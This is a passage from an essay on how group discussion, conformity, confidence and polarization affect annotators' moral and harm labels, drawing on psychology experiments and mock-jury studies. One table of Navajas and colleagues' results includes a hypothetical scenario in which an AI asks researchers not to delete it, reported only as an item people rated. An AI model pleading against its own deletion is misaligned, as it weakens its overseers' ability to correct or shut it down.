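The test can't support that claim. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two outcomes are equally likely, and "anything else" combines groups that adopted the minority's label with groups that never agreed. The test covered 136 groups, although 206 had three active members. The published statistic matches a split of 73 to 63, but the paper doesn't report which outcome was more common. If the majority had won 73 times, the minority had won 8 times and 55 disputes had stayed open, the test would have given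 the same result, even though the majority would have won 90 percent of the resolved disputes. Even that wouldn't prove groupthink, because a majority can also win by having better reasons.

### When one member does most of the writing

Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when their members contributed more equally to the discussion. They measured equality by dividing the least active member's word count by the most active member's, so a ratio of 1 means equal contributions. With their coefficient of −1.49, a group that has a 50 percent chance of agreement at a ratio of 0.2 would have about a 29 percent chance at a ratio of 0.8.

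This may only mean that people stop writing once they agree. An annotator persuaded by the first message has little to add, whereas two who remain unpersuaded keep answering each other and write similar amounts. Equal contributions would then result from a lasting disagreement rather than cause it.

But groups with unequal contributions were more often right when they did agree. This suggests that one member sometimes knew the relevant rule or had spotted a key detail, and explained it to the rest. The evidence is thin, because it comes only from resolved disputes with an official answer and is barely statistically significant. It doesn't justify letting one person dominate. Moral labels have no answer key, so if two annotators gave way to a talkative third, project staff would have to read the messages and ask the two whether they learned something or just gave up.

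Groups also did worse when their members thought the case needed more expertise than they had. If these groups agreed, they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. When several annotators say they lack the expertise for a case, it makes more sense to find someone who knows the subject than to continue the discussion.

### Reasons and moral labels

None of these accuracy scores are for moral labels. They show that annotators can correct one another when a sentence and a rule together determine the answer, so they apply best to labels based on a detailed policy. They are much less informative about disputes in which everyone understands the comment and the policy but weighs religious feeling against free speech differently.

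Moral labels sometimes depend on facts that only some annotators know. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, studies the labelling of language that demeans autistic people. One example is a sentence that is hard to judge by itself, but the surrounding sentences show that the writer is alluding to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. An annotator who recognizes the allusion can explain it to colleagues, who can then check the explanation against the text. They will then be judging the sentence with the same meaning in mind, though they may still disagree about how harmful it is.

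Annotators in that project first labelled sentences alone and later relabelled some together, using a rating scale, a series of questions and a ranking exercise. They also simplified the labelling scheme during the joint session. This is a useful result of discussion, but it makes changes in agreement hard to interpret, because people agree more easily when there are fewer categories. Rizvi also measured how consistently annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and treats the scores as a sign of the task's difficulty. Because annotators don't always repeat their own labels, some labels that change after discussion would have changed anyway. To measure the effect of discussion, a project needs a comparison group that relabels the same items without discussing them.

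The "irresolvable" option is worth keeping for moral labels, but the project should ask for each annotator's final private label first, and then ask separately whether the group could resolve the dispute. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, annotators who chose "irresolvable" no longer recorded their own view of the text. Yet someone can be certain that the comment about the Church is harmful and equally certain that a colleague will never agree. The project should also pay annotators for taking part and explaining themselves, because without an answer key, a bonus for agreeing on the right answer would reward any agreement.

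Each annotator who changes a label should say why. If the reason is a detail or a rule, someone outside the group can check it. If the reason is a value, such as the view that mocking a church hurts its members, checking won't settle the matter, and whether the change should count depends on what the labels are meant to record.

A project can also rule out group pressure by showing the reason to new annotators who never met the group, much as Chen and Zhang did with their guidelines. If the new annotators change their labels too, they may still be responding to a persuasive but bad argument, as people did in the MicroTalk prototype. Someone should therefore check the reason itself before the project relies on the new label.

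## Conformity to the majority and to confident members

Other people's votes, even without explanation, can change an annotator's label, and one colleague who sounds certain can do the same. Psychologists often study this influence with actors who pose as participants and give answers the researchers chose. The actors offer no arguments, so anyone who follows them is responding to the answers themselves.

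### Asch's experiment and its moral versions

In the 1950s, Asch placed one real participant in a group of actors and asked everyone to say which of several lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but on some trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, participants followed the actors on about a third of those trials, and three quarters of participants did so at least once. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reports that most who conformed later told Asch they thought they had misread the lines or didn't want to seem out of step. The first reason is an example of informational influence, and the second is an example of normative influence.

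PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) describes Franzen and Mader's repeat of the experiment with 210 people, mainly students in Bern. They report that participants followed the actors 33 percent of the time when they were not paid for correct answers and 25 percent when they were. On political statements, which have no correct answer, participants followed the actors 38 percent of the time.

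Kundu and Cummins (2013) replaced the lines with moral dilemmas. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists their result as a strong effect, but from only 33 students. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues later ran a larger version over video with 120 adults. Some answered alone, and others answered aloud after four actors, who always contradicted the answer most people had given in earlier research. Four additional dilemmas, on which the actors disagreed or gave the obvious answer, helped hide the study's purpose, which no participant guessed.

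| Is it acceptable to … | Actors' answer | "Yes", alone | "Yes", after the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs | No | 70% | 60% |
| stop a colleague from torturing a suspected art thief | No | 77% | 63% |
| shoot a dying sailor to save the rest of the crew | No | 68% | 57% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing | No | 78% | 62%* |
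| stop a waiter from serving a tyrant a fatal dish | Yes | 60% | 68% |
| end one patient's vital dialysis to spare two others nausea | Yes | 5% | 23%* |
| let a child be exploited to feed the family | Yes | 0% | 17%* |
| kill a healthy man for organs that would save five | Yes | 0% | 15%* |

*Statistically significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test.*

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are complex and subjective, but their figures suggest less. Nobody who answered alone would kill the healthy man, so the 15 percent who accepted it after the actors did were probably conforming. On the torture question, about 77 percent would have disagreed with the actors, and "yes" answers fell by 14 points, so about 18 percent of those people switched. The same calculation gives 14 to 21 percent for every dilemma, roughly half of Asch's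 rate. It assumes that nobody switched away from the actors' answer.

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, tested the same people twice, so they could see who changed their judgments. They first asked 103 Polish students privately whether the people in 20 short scenes were mainly good or mainly bad. In one scene, a woman gets a job only because her father is a close friend of the boss. About two weeks later, each student judged the scenes again, this time answering after three actors who contradicted all of the student's earlier answers. The students changed 43 percent of their judgments.

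Some of those changes would have happened anyway, and Bocian and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the scenes twice without pressure. They cite research in which moral judgments made about a week apart correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. If "good" and "bad" are equally common, a correlation of 0.65 means that (1 − 0.65)/2, or about 18 percent, of answers change without pressure. Group pressure might then explain around 25 of the 43 points, or fewer, since Bocian and colleagues chose scenes that people found ambivalent.

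In a second experiment, 138 British students faced three avatars in virtual reality. They changed 30 percent of their judgments when they believed people controlled the avatars and 26 percent when they believed an AI did, but the difference was not significant. People in the same room seem to exert more pressure than avatars, although the two experiments also took place in different countries.

None of these experiments collected a final private label, so they can't separate persuasion from normative influence. This matters less if a project keeps only the answers people give in front of each other, because the recorded labels will be the same either way.

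According to Simply Psychology, conformity rises until about three people oppose the participant and then levels off. It drops sharply when one other person disagrees with the majority, even if that person is also wrong. A project that plans to discuss an item on which one annotator disagrees with three others should therefore try to add a second person whose first private label matches that annotator's.

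### Which moral judgments change most

A moral label can record harm to somebody or a breach of manners, and annotators may hold one kind of judgment more firmly than the other. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality*, compared violations of moral norms, social norms and norms of decency. According to the systematic review, their main sample was 97 students, and conformity was higher on social norms and decency than on moral norms. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) found a similar difference in 132 preschoolers, who conformed more to their peers about conventions than about moral matters.

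Bocian and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. Their students changed 36 percent of judgments about breaches of social norms, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, but between 46 and 52 percent of judgments about unfairness, disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. Only judgments about people who harmed others were as stable, with 32 percent changed. The choice of scenes may explain much of this. Across the four scenes about social norms, the share of judgments changed ranged from 7 to 58 percent, so replacing one or two scenes could have reversed the comparison. It seems reasonable to expect a majority to change fewer labels for clear cruelty than for disrespect, but the evidence for a general ranking is weak.

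Conformity also depends on how people learn what the majority thinks. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues note that Lisciandra's team found conformity when participants answered aloud with actors, but not when they read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. Text feedback can still lead people to conform, however. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 363 people rate moral decisions online, first alone and then after seeing other people's ratings, and found that they tended to conform.

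Bostyn and Roets (2017) reported that people who saw how a majority had answered moral dilemmas conformed when the majority was deontological but not when it was consequentialist, a broader term that includes utilitarian views. One explanation is that people want to protect their reputations, because endorsing the sacrifice of someone for the greater good may make them look less trustworthy. But Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that Bostyn and Roets measured judgments only after participants had seen the majority's answers, so they couldn't observe anyone strategically changing an answer.

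The video experiment shows no clear asymmetry between utilitarian and deontological pressure in the four dilemmas that fit those categories. In the submarine and bomb cases, where the actors took the deontological side, about 16 and 21 percent of those who would have disagreed followed them. In the cases of the child and the healthy man, where the actors took the utilitarian side, the figures were 17 and 15 percent. The last two results were significant mainly because a rise from zero is easier to detect than an equal change near the middle. Three of the experiment's four significant results came from dilemmas on which the actors said "yes", which Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues count as utilitarian pressure, but "yes" was not always the utilitarian answer. Stopping the waiter protects the tyrant's life, and letting one patient die to spare two others nausea does not produce the best consequences.

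In *Opposing Torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) exposed people who opposed torture to an apparent majority in favour of it, and those with stronger moral convictions about the issue conformed less. The researchers couldn't assign convictions at random, so another trait might explain the difference. If conviction does reduce conformity, a group with two unsure members and one who feels strongly will tend to move towards the third member's view, which improves the label only if that member judges well.

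### Votes on how to punish someone

Rating the severity of a violation is close to choosing a punishment. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Crowdsourcing punishment*, studied how other people's choices affect such decisions in five experiments with 399 participants. In most of them, one player divided $10 unfairly, for example by keeping $9 and offering the victim $1. The participant could raise the victim's payment to match the unfair player's, or reverse the split so that the unfair player got the smaller share. The victim received the same amount either way, so anyone who chose the reversal did so to punish.

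In the first experiment, participants decided alone and later decided again after seeing four other people's choices. They punished more often when more of the four had punished, by up to 30 percentage points. This is better evidence than Bocian and colleagues' count of changed answers because the choices participants made alone served as a baseline. In later versions, the shift reached 40 points when participants were the victims and nearly 30 when they decided as jurors on someone else's behalf, which is the position annotators are usually in.

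Son and colleagues also analysed reaction times with a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Each additional vote for punishment counted as evidence for punishing, and participants needed less evidence when the others had formed a majority than when they were evenly split. The majority's choice determined the payments in this game, so a participant's vote mattered most when the others were tied. An annotator who knows that a majority has already settled the label likewise has less reason to read the item carefully.

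In the second experiment, participants decided before the rest of their group, so they couldn't see its choices, but they had seen what earlier groups did. They still punished more if the group in the most recent comparable case had punished more, although the effect was weaker. Peer feedback on one comment may therefore influence an annotator's "first private label" on the next, which is another reason to collect all the first private labels before anyone sees how others answered.

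In the last experiment, participants read about thefts and assaults and rated the deserved punishment from 0 to 100. Ratings again rose with the proportion of others who favoured severe punishment, but this time the effect was about twice as large for jurors as for victims. Impartial people therefore aren't reliably harder to influence. Son and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have reversed because the choices were hypothetical or the offences more serious.

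### How feedback narrows the spread

Suppose three annotators rate a comment's harmfulness 2, 3 and 9 on the scale from 0 to 10. The project shows them the average, 4.67, and each moves halfway towards it. Their ratings become 3.33, 3.83 and 6.83. The average is still 4.67, but the standard deviation has halved from 3.79 to 1.89. The labels look twice as consistent, although the annotators have learned nothing new about the comment.

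In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some students saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of the others' estimates, and some saw neither. Feedback reduced the spread of estimates and made students more confident, but it did not make the collective answer more accurate.

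In a published reply, Farrell (2011) pointed out that feedback had made the individual estimates more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues answered that individuals can improve while the group develops tunnel vision. A formula shows why both can be right:

Average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the answers

If feedback reduces the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) without moving the mean, the average squared error of the individual ratings must fall. Suppose a written policy makes 9 the correct rating in the example. The average squared error falls from 28.3 to 21.2, even though the mean is no closer to 9 and the only annotator who was right has moved to 6.83. Without an answer key, the improvement Farrell described amounts to annotators moving closer to one another.

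In experiments with 1,360 people, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that feedback can also make group averages more accurate when everyone has equal influence, because people with better estimates tended to revise less. When one central person influenced everyone else, whether the average improved depended on that person's estimate. The first finding is weak evidence that feedback improves moral labels, since the people who revise least may simply have the strongest convictions.

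*The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2022) found that when people choose between two categories, exchanging views tends to enlarge the initial majority whether or not it is right. If eight of thirteen annotators call a comment harmless and eleven do so after feedback, the three extra votes don't make "harmless" a better label.

An annotation experiment found comparable effects with suggestions from a language model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to tag the themes of community conversations, a subjective task with several plausible answers. Annotators who saw suggested tags often adopted them, which changed the label distribution. In the main experiments, they also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did not do significantly better on comprehension questions. Peers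 might have more or less influence than a model, but annotators who feel surer after feedback haven't necessarily understood the item better.

### Why annotators follow confident colleagues

Annotators often can't check whether a colleague has read an item correctly, so how sure the colleague sounds is a convenient clue. In experiments by Price and Stone (2004), people judged the more confident of two financial advisers to be more knowledgeable, even though that adviser was overconfident. Price and Stone called this the "confidence heuristic". The heuristic works when people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones and mean roughly the same thing by "sure".

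Confident judgments are sometimes more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about science and technology after reading a debate between two AI systems. Overall, 61.3 percent of the judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The questions had factual answers and the participants had just read arguments for both sides, so they had good grounds for feeling more or less certain.

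*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that the more confident answer is not always the more accurate one. Koriat paired the answers of people who had never met and chose whichever answer came with more confidence. This method beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence reflects how widely others share an answer, so it indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is correct.

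He explains this by assuming that people draw on a shared set of considerations and feel sure when the ones that come to mind agree. Suppose 70 percent of the considerations about a comment suggest that it is harmless, and each annotator thinks of three at random. The annotator goes with the majority of the three and feels certain if all three agree.

- The chance that at least two suggest "harmless" is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. The chance that all three do is 0.343, so 44 percent of the annotators who choose "harmless" feel certain.
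- The chance that at least two suggest "harmful" is 0.216. The chance that all three do is 0.027, so only 12.5 percent of the annotators who choose "harmful" feel certain.

The majority is more confident, although the calculation does not take into account which label is right. Koriat and Adiv (2011) found the same link between confidence and popularity for social attitudes, which have no correct answers. This makes confidence a particularly poor guide to moral labels. Annotators who share a background may feel certain about the comment on the Catholic Church because they all make the same associations. Annotators with a different background could be just as certain of the opposite label.

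### Confidence compared with arguments

Good arguments can overcome confidence. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people reasoning problems, then showed them arguments against their answers with no sign of how confident the writers were. Many participants changed to the right answer and hardly any to a wrong one, and the most confident were as likely to change as the least confident. When people solved problems in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve similar problems alone, so they had understood the argument and weren't just deferring to the person who made it.

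The problems Trouche and colleagues tested have solutions that a person can recognize as correct after an explanation. They didn't test disputes about values, where confidence probably has more influence because no explanation can settle the matter that way.

Carro and colleagues studied panels of language models rather than people. When the judges were all copies of one model, they found that those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (25.8 versus 17.7 percent in panels of three). In panels that mixed models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often.

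A project that already collects written reasons can show them to the group before anyone states a label or confidence level, and still record confidence privately for later analysis. Staff should be wary of treating the new labels as corrections if they find that annotators mostly move towards the label of whoever reported the highest confidence, regardless of the reasons given.

### When one annotator counts for more

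Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, citing Sunstein, note that people who are highly confident or have high status are less likely to conform. Such people can therefore influence a group in two ways, because others move towards them and they are less likely to move towards others.

Return to the annotators who rated a comment 2, 3 and 9. If all three have equal influence, the group arrives at 4.67, just below the midpoint of 5. Now suppose the third is so sure that the others give that rating a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for each of theirs:

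0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4

The group label has crossed the midpoint, although two of the group's three members rated the comment well on the harmless side. If everyone adopts 6.4, the recorded labels will agree perfectly. A less dominant member could also move the label past the midpoint. With the remaining weight divided equally, the result passes 5 once the third annotator's weight exceeds about 0.385, compared with 0.333 under equal influence. The median of the first private labels would stay at 3, so a project should compare it with the group label before accepting the result. A confident member can also pull a group towards the middle, as happens in some three-person discussions of moral questions.

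Speaking order can give some people's labels more weight than others', even when no one is more confident. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how people who decide one after another may sensibly ignore their own information, which they called an informational cascade. Suppose thirteen annotators apply a policy, and each has a 70 percent chance of reading an item correctly. They announce their labels in turn, each following their own reading until one label is two votes ahead, after which everyone repeats that label.

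When thirteen annotators announce their labels in turn, and each one's own reading is right 70 percent of the time, the first pair to agree settles the group's label. The chance that a given pair is right is 0.7² = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3² = 0.09, so the group ends up wrong in about 0.09/0.58, or 16 percent, of cases. If the thirteen label independently and the project takes a majority vote, the group is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. The later annotators aren't trying to please anyone, but their own readings are lost because nobody hears them. Real annotators are less uniform than this, but the problem is easy to fix by revealing all the labels at once.

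High-status members can have the same effect as early speakers. Torrance (1954) gave a reasoning problem to bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews accepted the right answer 94 percent of the time when the pilot had it, but only 63 percent when the gunner did. The answer was correct in both cases, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. Military crews have an unusually strict hierarchy, but annotation teams also have leads, senior reviewers and people known to have written the policy. These people should give their labels last, or stay out of the discussion and only answer questions about what the policy says. Hiding names, as Delphi does, would also conceal who holds which view, but annotators who see the vote count would still know which side has the majority.

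## When discussion makes ratings more extreme

Discussion can move a group's average rating as well as pull individual ratings towards it. If annotators simply gave way to one another, the average would stay roughly where it was. James Stoner found a shift in the average in 1961 using "choice dilemmas", in which people advise an imaginary person who must choose between a safe option with a fairly good outcome and a risky option that could turn out much better. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, people recommended considerably more risk than they had alone. Psychologists named this the "risky shift".

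Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, credit Myers and Arenson (1972) with showing that the risky shift was only one case of group polarization. Moscovici and Zavalloni had found the same pattern in 1969 with attitudes unrelated to risk. French students started with a good opinion of de Gaulle and a poor one of Americans, and discussion strengthened both. Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of earlier experiments confirmed the effect, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. By 1995, Brauer and colleagues could refer to more than 200 studies.

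The classic finding that discussion makes ratings more extreme applies to groups whose members all lean the same way before they talk. Annotators who meet because they disagree about a comment often don't meet this condition, so the classic studies are a poor guide to how discussion will affect their ratings. The studies apply better to a panel that agrees a comment is harmful and is discussing how harmful it is.

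### Why like-minded groups move

One explanation is that members learn new arguments. Each person knows only some of the reasons for and against an act, and a group that leans one way knows more reasons for that side. When members share what they know, each hears mostly reasons that support the view they already had.

Suppose three annotators are judging an act. Each knows two reasons against it and one reason for it, and they have no reasons in common. If they share everything, all three will know six reasons against and three for. An annotator who judges by how many more reasons there are against the act than for it will now find it much worse, because that difference has grown from one to three. Someone who judges by the ratio won't change their rating, because six to three is the same as two to one.

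New arguments therefore don't guarantee polarization. The outcome also depends on which reasons the annotators already share and which ones they bother to mention.

| Situation | Reasons against | Reasons for | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator before talking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| After sharing everything, with no overlap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 1 |
| After sharing everything, if all knew the same three reasons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
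| After sharing only the reasons against, with no overlap | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 to 1 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because Brauer and colleagues note that people tend to give arguments that favour their initial attitude. Each annotator then hears four new reasons against the act and none for it, so even someone who judges by the ratio will become more extreme. A project can reduce this bias by asking every annotator to write down the best reason on each side before the discussion and circulating the whole list.

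Another explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Many people like to think they hold the right values a little more strongly than the average person. An annotator might give an insult 7 out of 10 for harm and think this strict, then discover that two colleagues gave it 7 or 8. To remain stricter than average, the annotator has to raise the score. If everyone does this, the average rises even though nobody has said anything new about the insult.

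Both explanations have experimental support. In some studies that Brauer and colleagues cite, people became more extreme after reading new arguments without knowing what the other members thought. In others, they did so after seeing only the distribution of answers. Sanders and Baron (1977) argued that people shift because of comparison and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Isenberg's meta-analysis found evidence for both processes, with larger effects for arguments.

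A project may want to keep a shift in ratings that comes from new arguments, but a rater's wish to be stricter than their colleagues has nothing to do with the comment being rated.

The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed a third explanation, based on group identity. People who think of themselves as members of a group adopt what they see as its typical view, and they exaggerate that view when it sets them apart from outsiders. Competition between groups can have a similar effect on attitudes. In the Robbers Cave experiment, which Brauer and colleagues describe, boys' opinions of a rival group became more extreme after the experimenters held a series of athletic contests. If this explanation is right, a project that tells annotators they are "the conservative panel" gives them a reason to answer as they think conservatives should.

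### Repeating one's own view

All three explanations concern what people learn about others. But people in a discussion also state their own opinion, often several times, and Brauer and colleagues suspected that this alone makes them more extreme. Researchers can't separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of hearing others in an ordinary discussion, because people do both on the same topics.

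They therefore replaced the discussion with a strict schedule. They formed 35 groups of four students who were on the same side of five political issues, such as national health care. They added a sixth issue on which the members disagreed, because students in a pilot test had noticed that they agreed about everything and stopped taking the task seriously. The students met in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, one spoke about an assigned issue for up to 30 seconds, and then the other did the same. Listeners could not ask questions or reply. The schedule determined how often each student spoke about an issue (zero to six times) and heard others speak about it (zero to five times), and the two numbers were almost uncorrelated.

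Afterwards the students rated the issues on a scale where the most extreme answer was 14 points from the middle. Each time a student had spoken about an issue, their rating moved an average of 0.09 points further from the middle, so six statements would add about half a point if the effect is linear. Hearing an issue more often had no reliable effect. Each additional person heard from added 0.21 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hearing a point from several colleagues therefore seems to matter more than hearing one colleague repeat it.

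These effects are small. Ratings of issues the groups had discussed ended up about one point further from the middle than ratings of issues they hadn't, after adjustment for initial ratings. This comparison is weaker than the others because the groups discussed the issues on which they already agreed, and those issues may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Repetition had more effect in some groups than in others. Brauer and colleagues transcribed statements from 16 groups and found that speakers became more extreme when members took up one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). In most of the 16 groups, repetition had had an unusually large or unusually small effect, and such a selection tends to exaggerate a correlation. But a second experiment supported the finding. Repetition had a stronger effect when group members were told to use one another's arguments than when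 they were told to avoid doing so.

An annotator can therefore leave a discussion with a more extreme rating and no new reason for it. Writing down a reason once with a first private label should do little harm, since one statement shifts a rating by about a tenth of a point on that scale. A long meeting in which three people keep agreeing is riskier. A facilitator can keep a visible list of the reasons given and ask only for additions.

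### Mock juries and the severity shift

Deciding on a punishment as a juror is similar to rating the severity of a violation. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors gave their own judgments before deliberating. Some rated how severely a defendant deserved to be punished, and others chose an amount of punitive damages, which is money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation.

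On the rating scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts. When juries set dollar awards, they generally awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a "severity shift" and attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one.

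Part of a gap between a jury's award and the amount its median member favoured could arise without any persuasion. Suppose six jurors favour $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is $1 million, so a jury that averaged its members' amounts would appear to have become four times as severe. Averaging can't explain the whole gap, because in 27 percent of the juries the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured. An average can't exceed the highest amount, and can equal it only if all the jurors favour the same amount.

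Most severity scales for moral labels have a fixed top, so the results for ratings apply to them more directly than the results for dollars. The dollar results are a reason for caution with open-ended questions, such as how many days a platform should suspend someone for a comment. They also suggest that discussion may not make such numbers more consistent. Individual jurors' dollar amounts were erratic, and deliberation made them more erratic.

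### Two cities in Colorado

Annotation projects sometimes recruit a panel from each region and compare them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, did something similar with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in groups only with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

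The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Differences of opinion shrank within the groups and grew between the cities.

The experiment's 63 participants formed only about ten groups of six, and members of a group influence one another, so it provides far less independent evidence than 63 people answering separately would. Its agreement with many earlier studies makes it more convincing. For example, Myers and Bishop found in 1970 that discussion among people with similar racial attitudes widened the gap between more and less prejudiced groups.

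Few people in either city's groups disagreed with the local majority, so the experiment shows what happens when a project separates annotators by outlook before they talk. We can't tell from it what would have happened if residents of the two cities had talked to each other.

### Groups with members on both sides

Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, put people with opposing views together in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. They reasoned that the two main explanations of polarization predict different results. The two subgroups should move apart if people compare themselves with those on their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each subgroup hears reasons it hadn't considered. The subgroups moved much closer together. Ordinary group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

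The result supports the explanation based on arguments, though not decisively, because people might compare themselves with the whole group instead of their own side. In that case, comparison would also draw them together.

Discussion can make a mixed group's average leaning either more or less extreme. Suppose two annotators know the same two reasons against an act, and a third knows two reasons for it. Subtracting the reasons for from the reasons against gives 2, 2 and −2, so on average they lean against the act by 0.67. After they share everything, each knows two reasons on both sides and the difference is 0. But if the first two had each known two different reasons, everyone would end up with four against and two for, a difference of 2, and the group would lean against the act more strongly than before. A majority has more to add to a discussion when its members know different arguments.

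Vinokur and Burnstein also found less depolarization on popular topics, possibly because people had already heard most of the arguments. Annotators may likewise change their ratings more after discussing an obscure gap in a policy than after discussing abortion.

### Navajas and colleagues' experiment

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to moral labelling. The researchers tested people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and at the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver. They analysed only groups with complete answers, which left 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver.

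People listened to short moral scenarios and had 30 seconds for each to rate how acceptable an action was, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three with people from neighbouring rows, which made them less likely to be talking to friends. Each group discussed each scenario for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating, or an X if its members couldn't agree. The speakers told everyone there was no advantage in reaching agreement. In Buenos Aires, people then rated every action again on their own.

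The table shows the average rating at each stage, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Action | First private rating | Group rating | Final private rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings secretly commit incest once | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Parents smother a crying baby to hide the family from soldiers | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| A couple chooses a legal abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
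| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |
| The same AI case, in Vancouver | 7.2 (2.9) | 8.1 (1.9) | Not collected |
| A company lets parents choose embryos by traits such as height, in Vancouver | 3.6 (3.2) | 2.9 (2.7) | Not collected |

After discussion, ratings of the siblings and the parents moved towards the midpoint of 5, while ratings of the AI case moved away from it in both cities. The group ratings in this table call for some caution because they come only from groups that reached agreement, and members' initial ratings were closer together in those groups than in the rest.

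More surprisingly, in three of the four Buenos Aires cases, the whole crowd's final private ratings had a higher standard deviation than its ratings before discussion. A project that checks agreement only within each group could miss this.

### How often the groups polarized

Navajas and colleagues measured polarization by comparing the average of each group's private ratings before and after discussion, which they could do only in Buenos Aires. The average moved away from the midpoint in 41.1 percent of debates and towards it in 42.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. It didn't change in the remaining 16.4 percent.

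The movements towards the midpoint were larger, at 1.49 points on average compared with 1.11 for movements away from it. Taken together, these figures mean that the average debate moved the group's ratings about 0.18 points towards the midpoint:

0.411 × 1.11 − 0.425 × 1.49 ≈ −0.18

The scale may account for part of the difference in size. A group with an average of 9 can move only one point further out but four points in before it reaches the midpoint. The calculation also counts movement past the midpoint as depolarization, so a group that goes from 6 to 2 counts as moving four points "towards" 5, although it began one point away and ended three points away. Navajas and colleagues' data show that group polarization is far from inevitable when people discuss contested moral questions, but they don't support the claim that mixed groups usually become moderate.

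### Confident people in the middle

The groups were more likely to agree when their members' first ratings were close together. They also agreed more often when the person whose rating lay between the other two was confident and the other two were less confident. This middle person's first rating influenced the group's shared rating more than either of the other ratings did, and its influence grew with the person's confidence.

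Navajas and colleagues use the term "confident grays" for people who hold moderate views with high confidence. People who chose ratings near the middle were usually less certain than people at the ends of the scale, but 29.4 percent of those who gave the abortion case a 5 rated their confidence 8 or higher.

Navajas and colleagues believe that these people act as mediators who can present each side's case to the other. Some of the evidence fits this well. In groups that agreed, the final private rating of the person at one end of the scale partly reflected the first rating of the person at the other end. This link was stronger when the person in the middle was confident, and it was absent in groups that failed to agree.

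But nobody recorded what the groups said in their two minutes, so mediation is an inference from the ratings. Simple compromise would also explain why the middle rating carries so much weight, though not why its weight increases with confidence. In a group with ratings of 2, 5 and 9, the person who rated 2 would rather settle on 5 than on 9, and the person who rated 9 would rather settle on 5 than on 2, even if the middle person says nothing.

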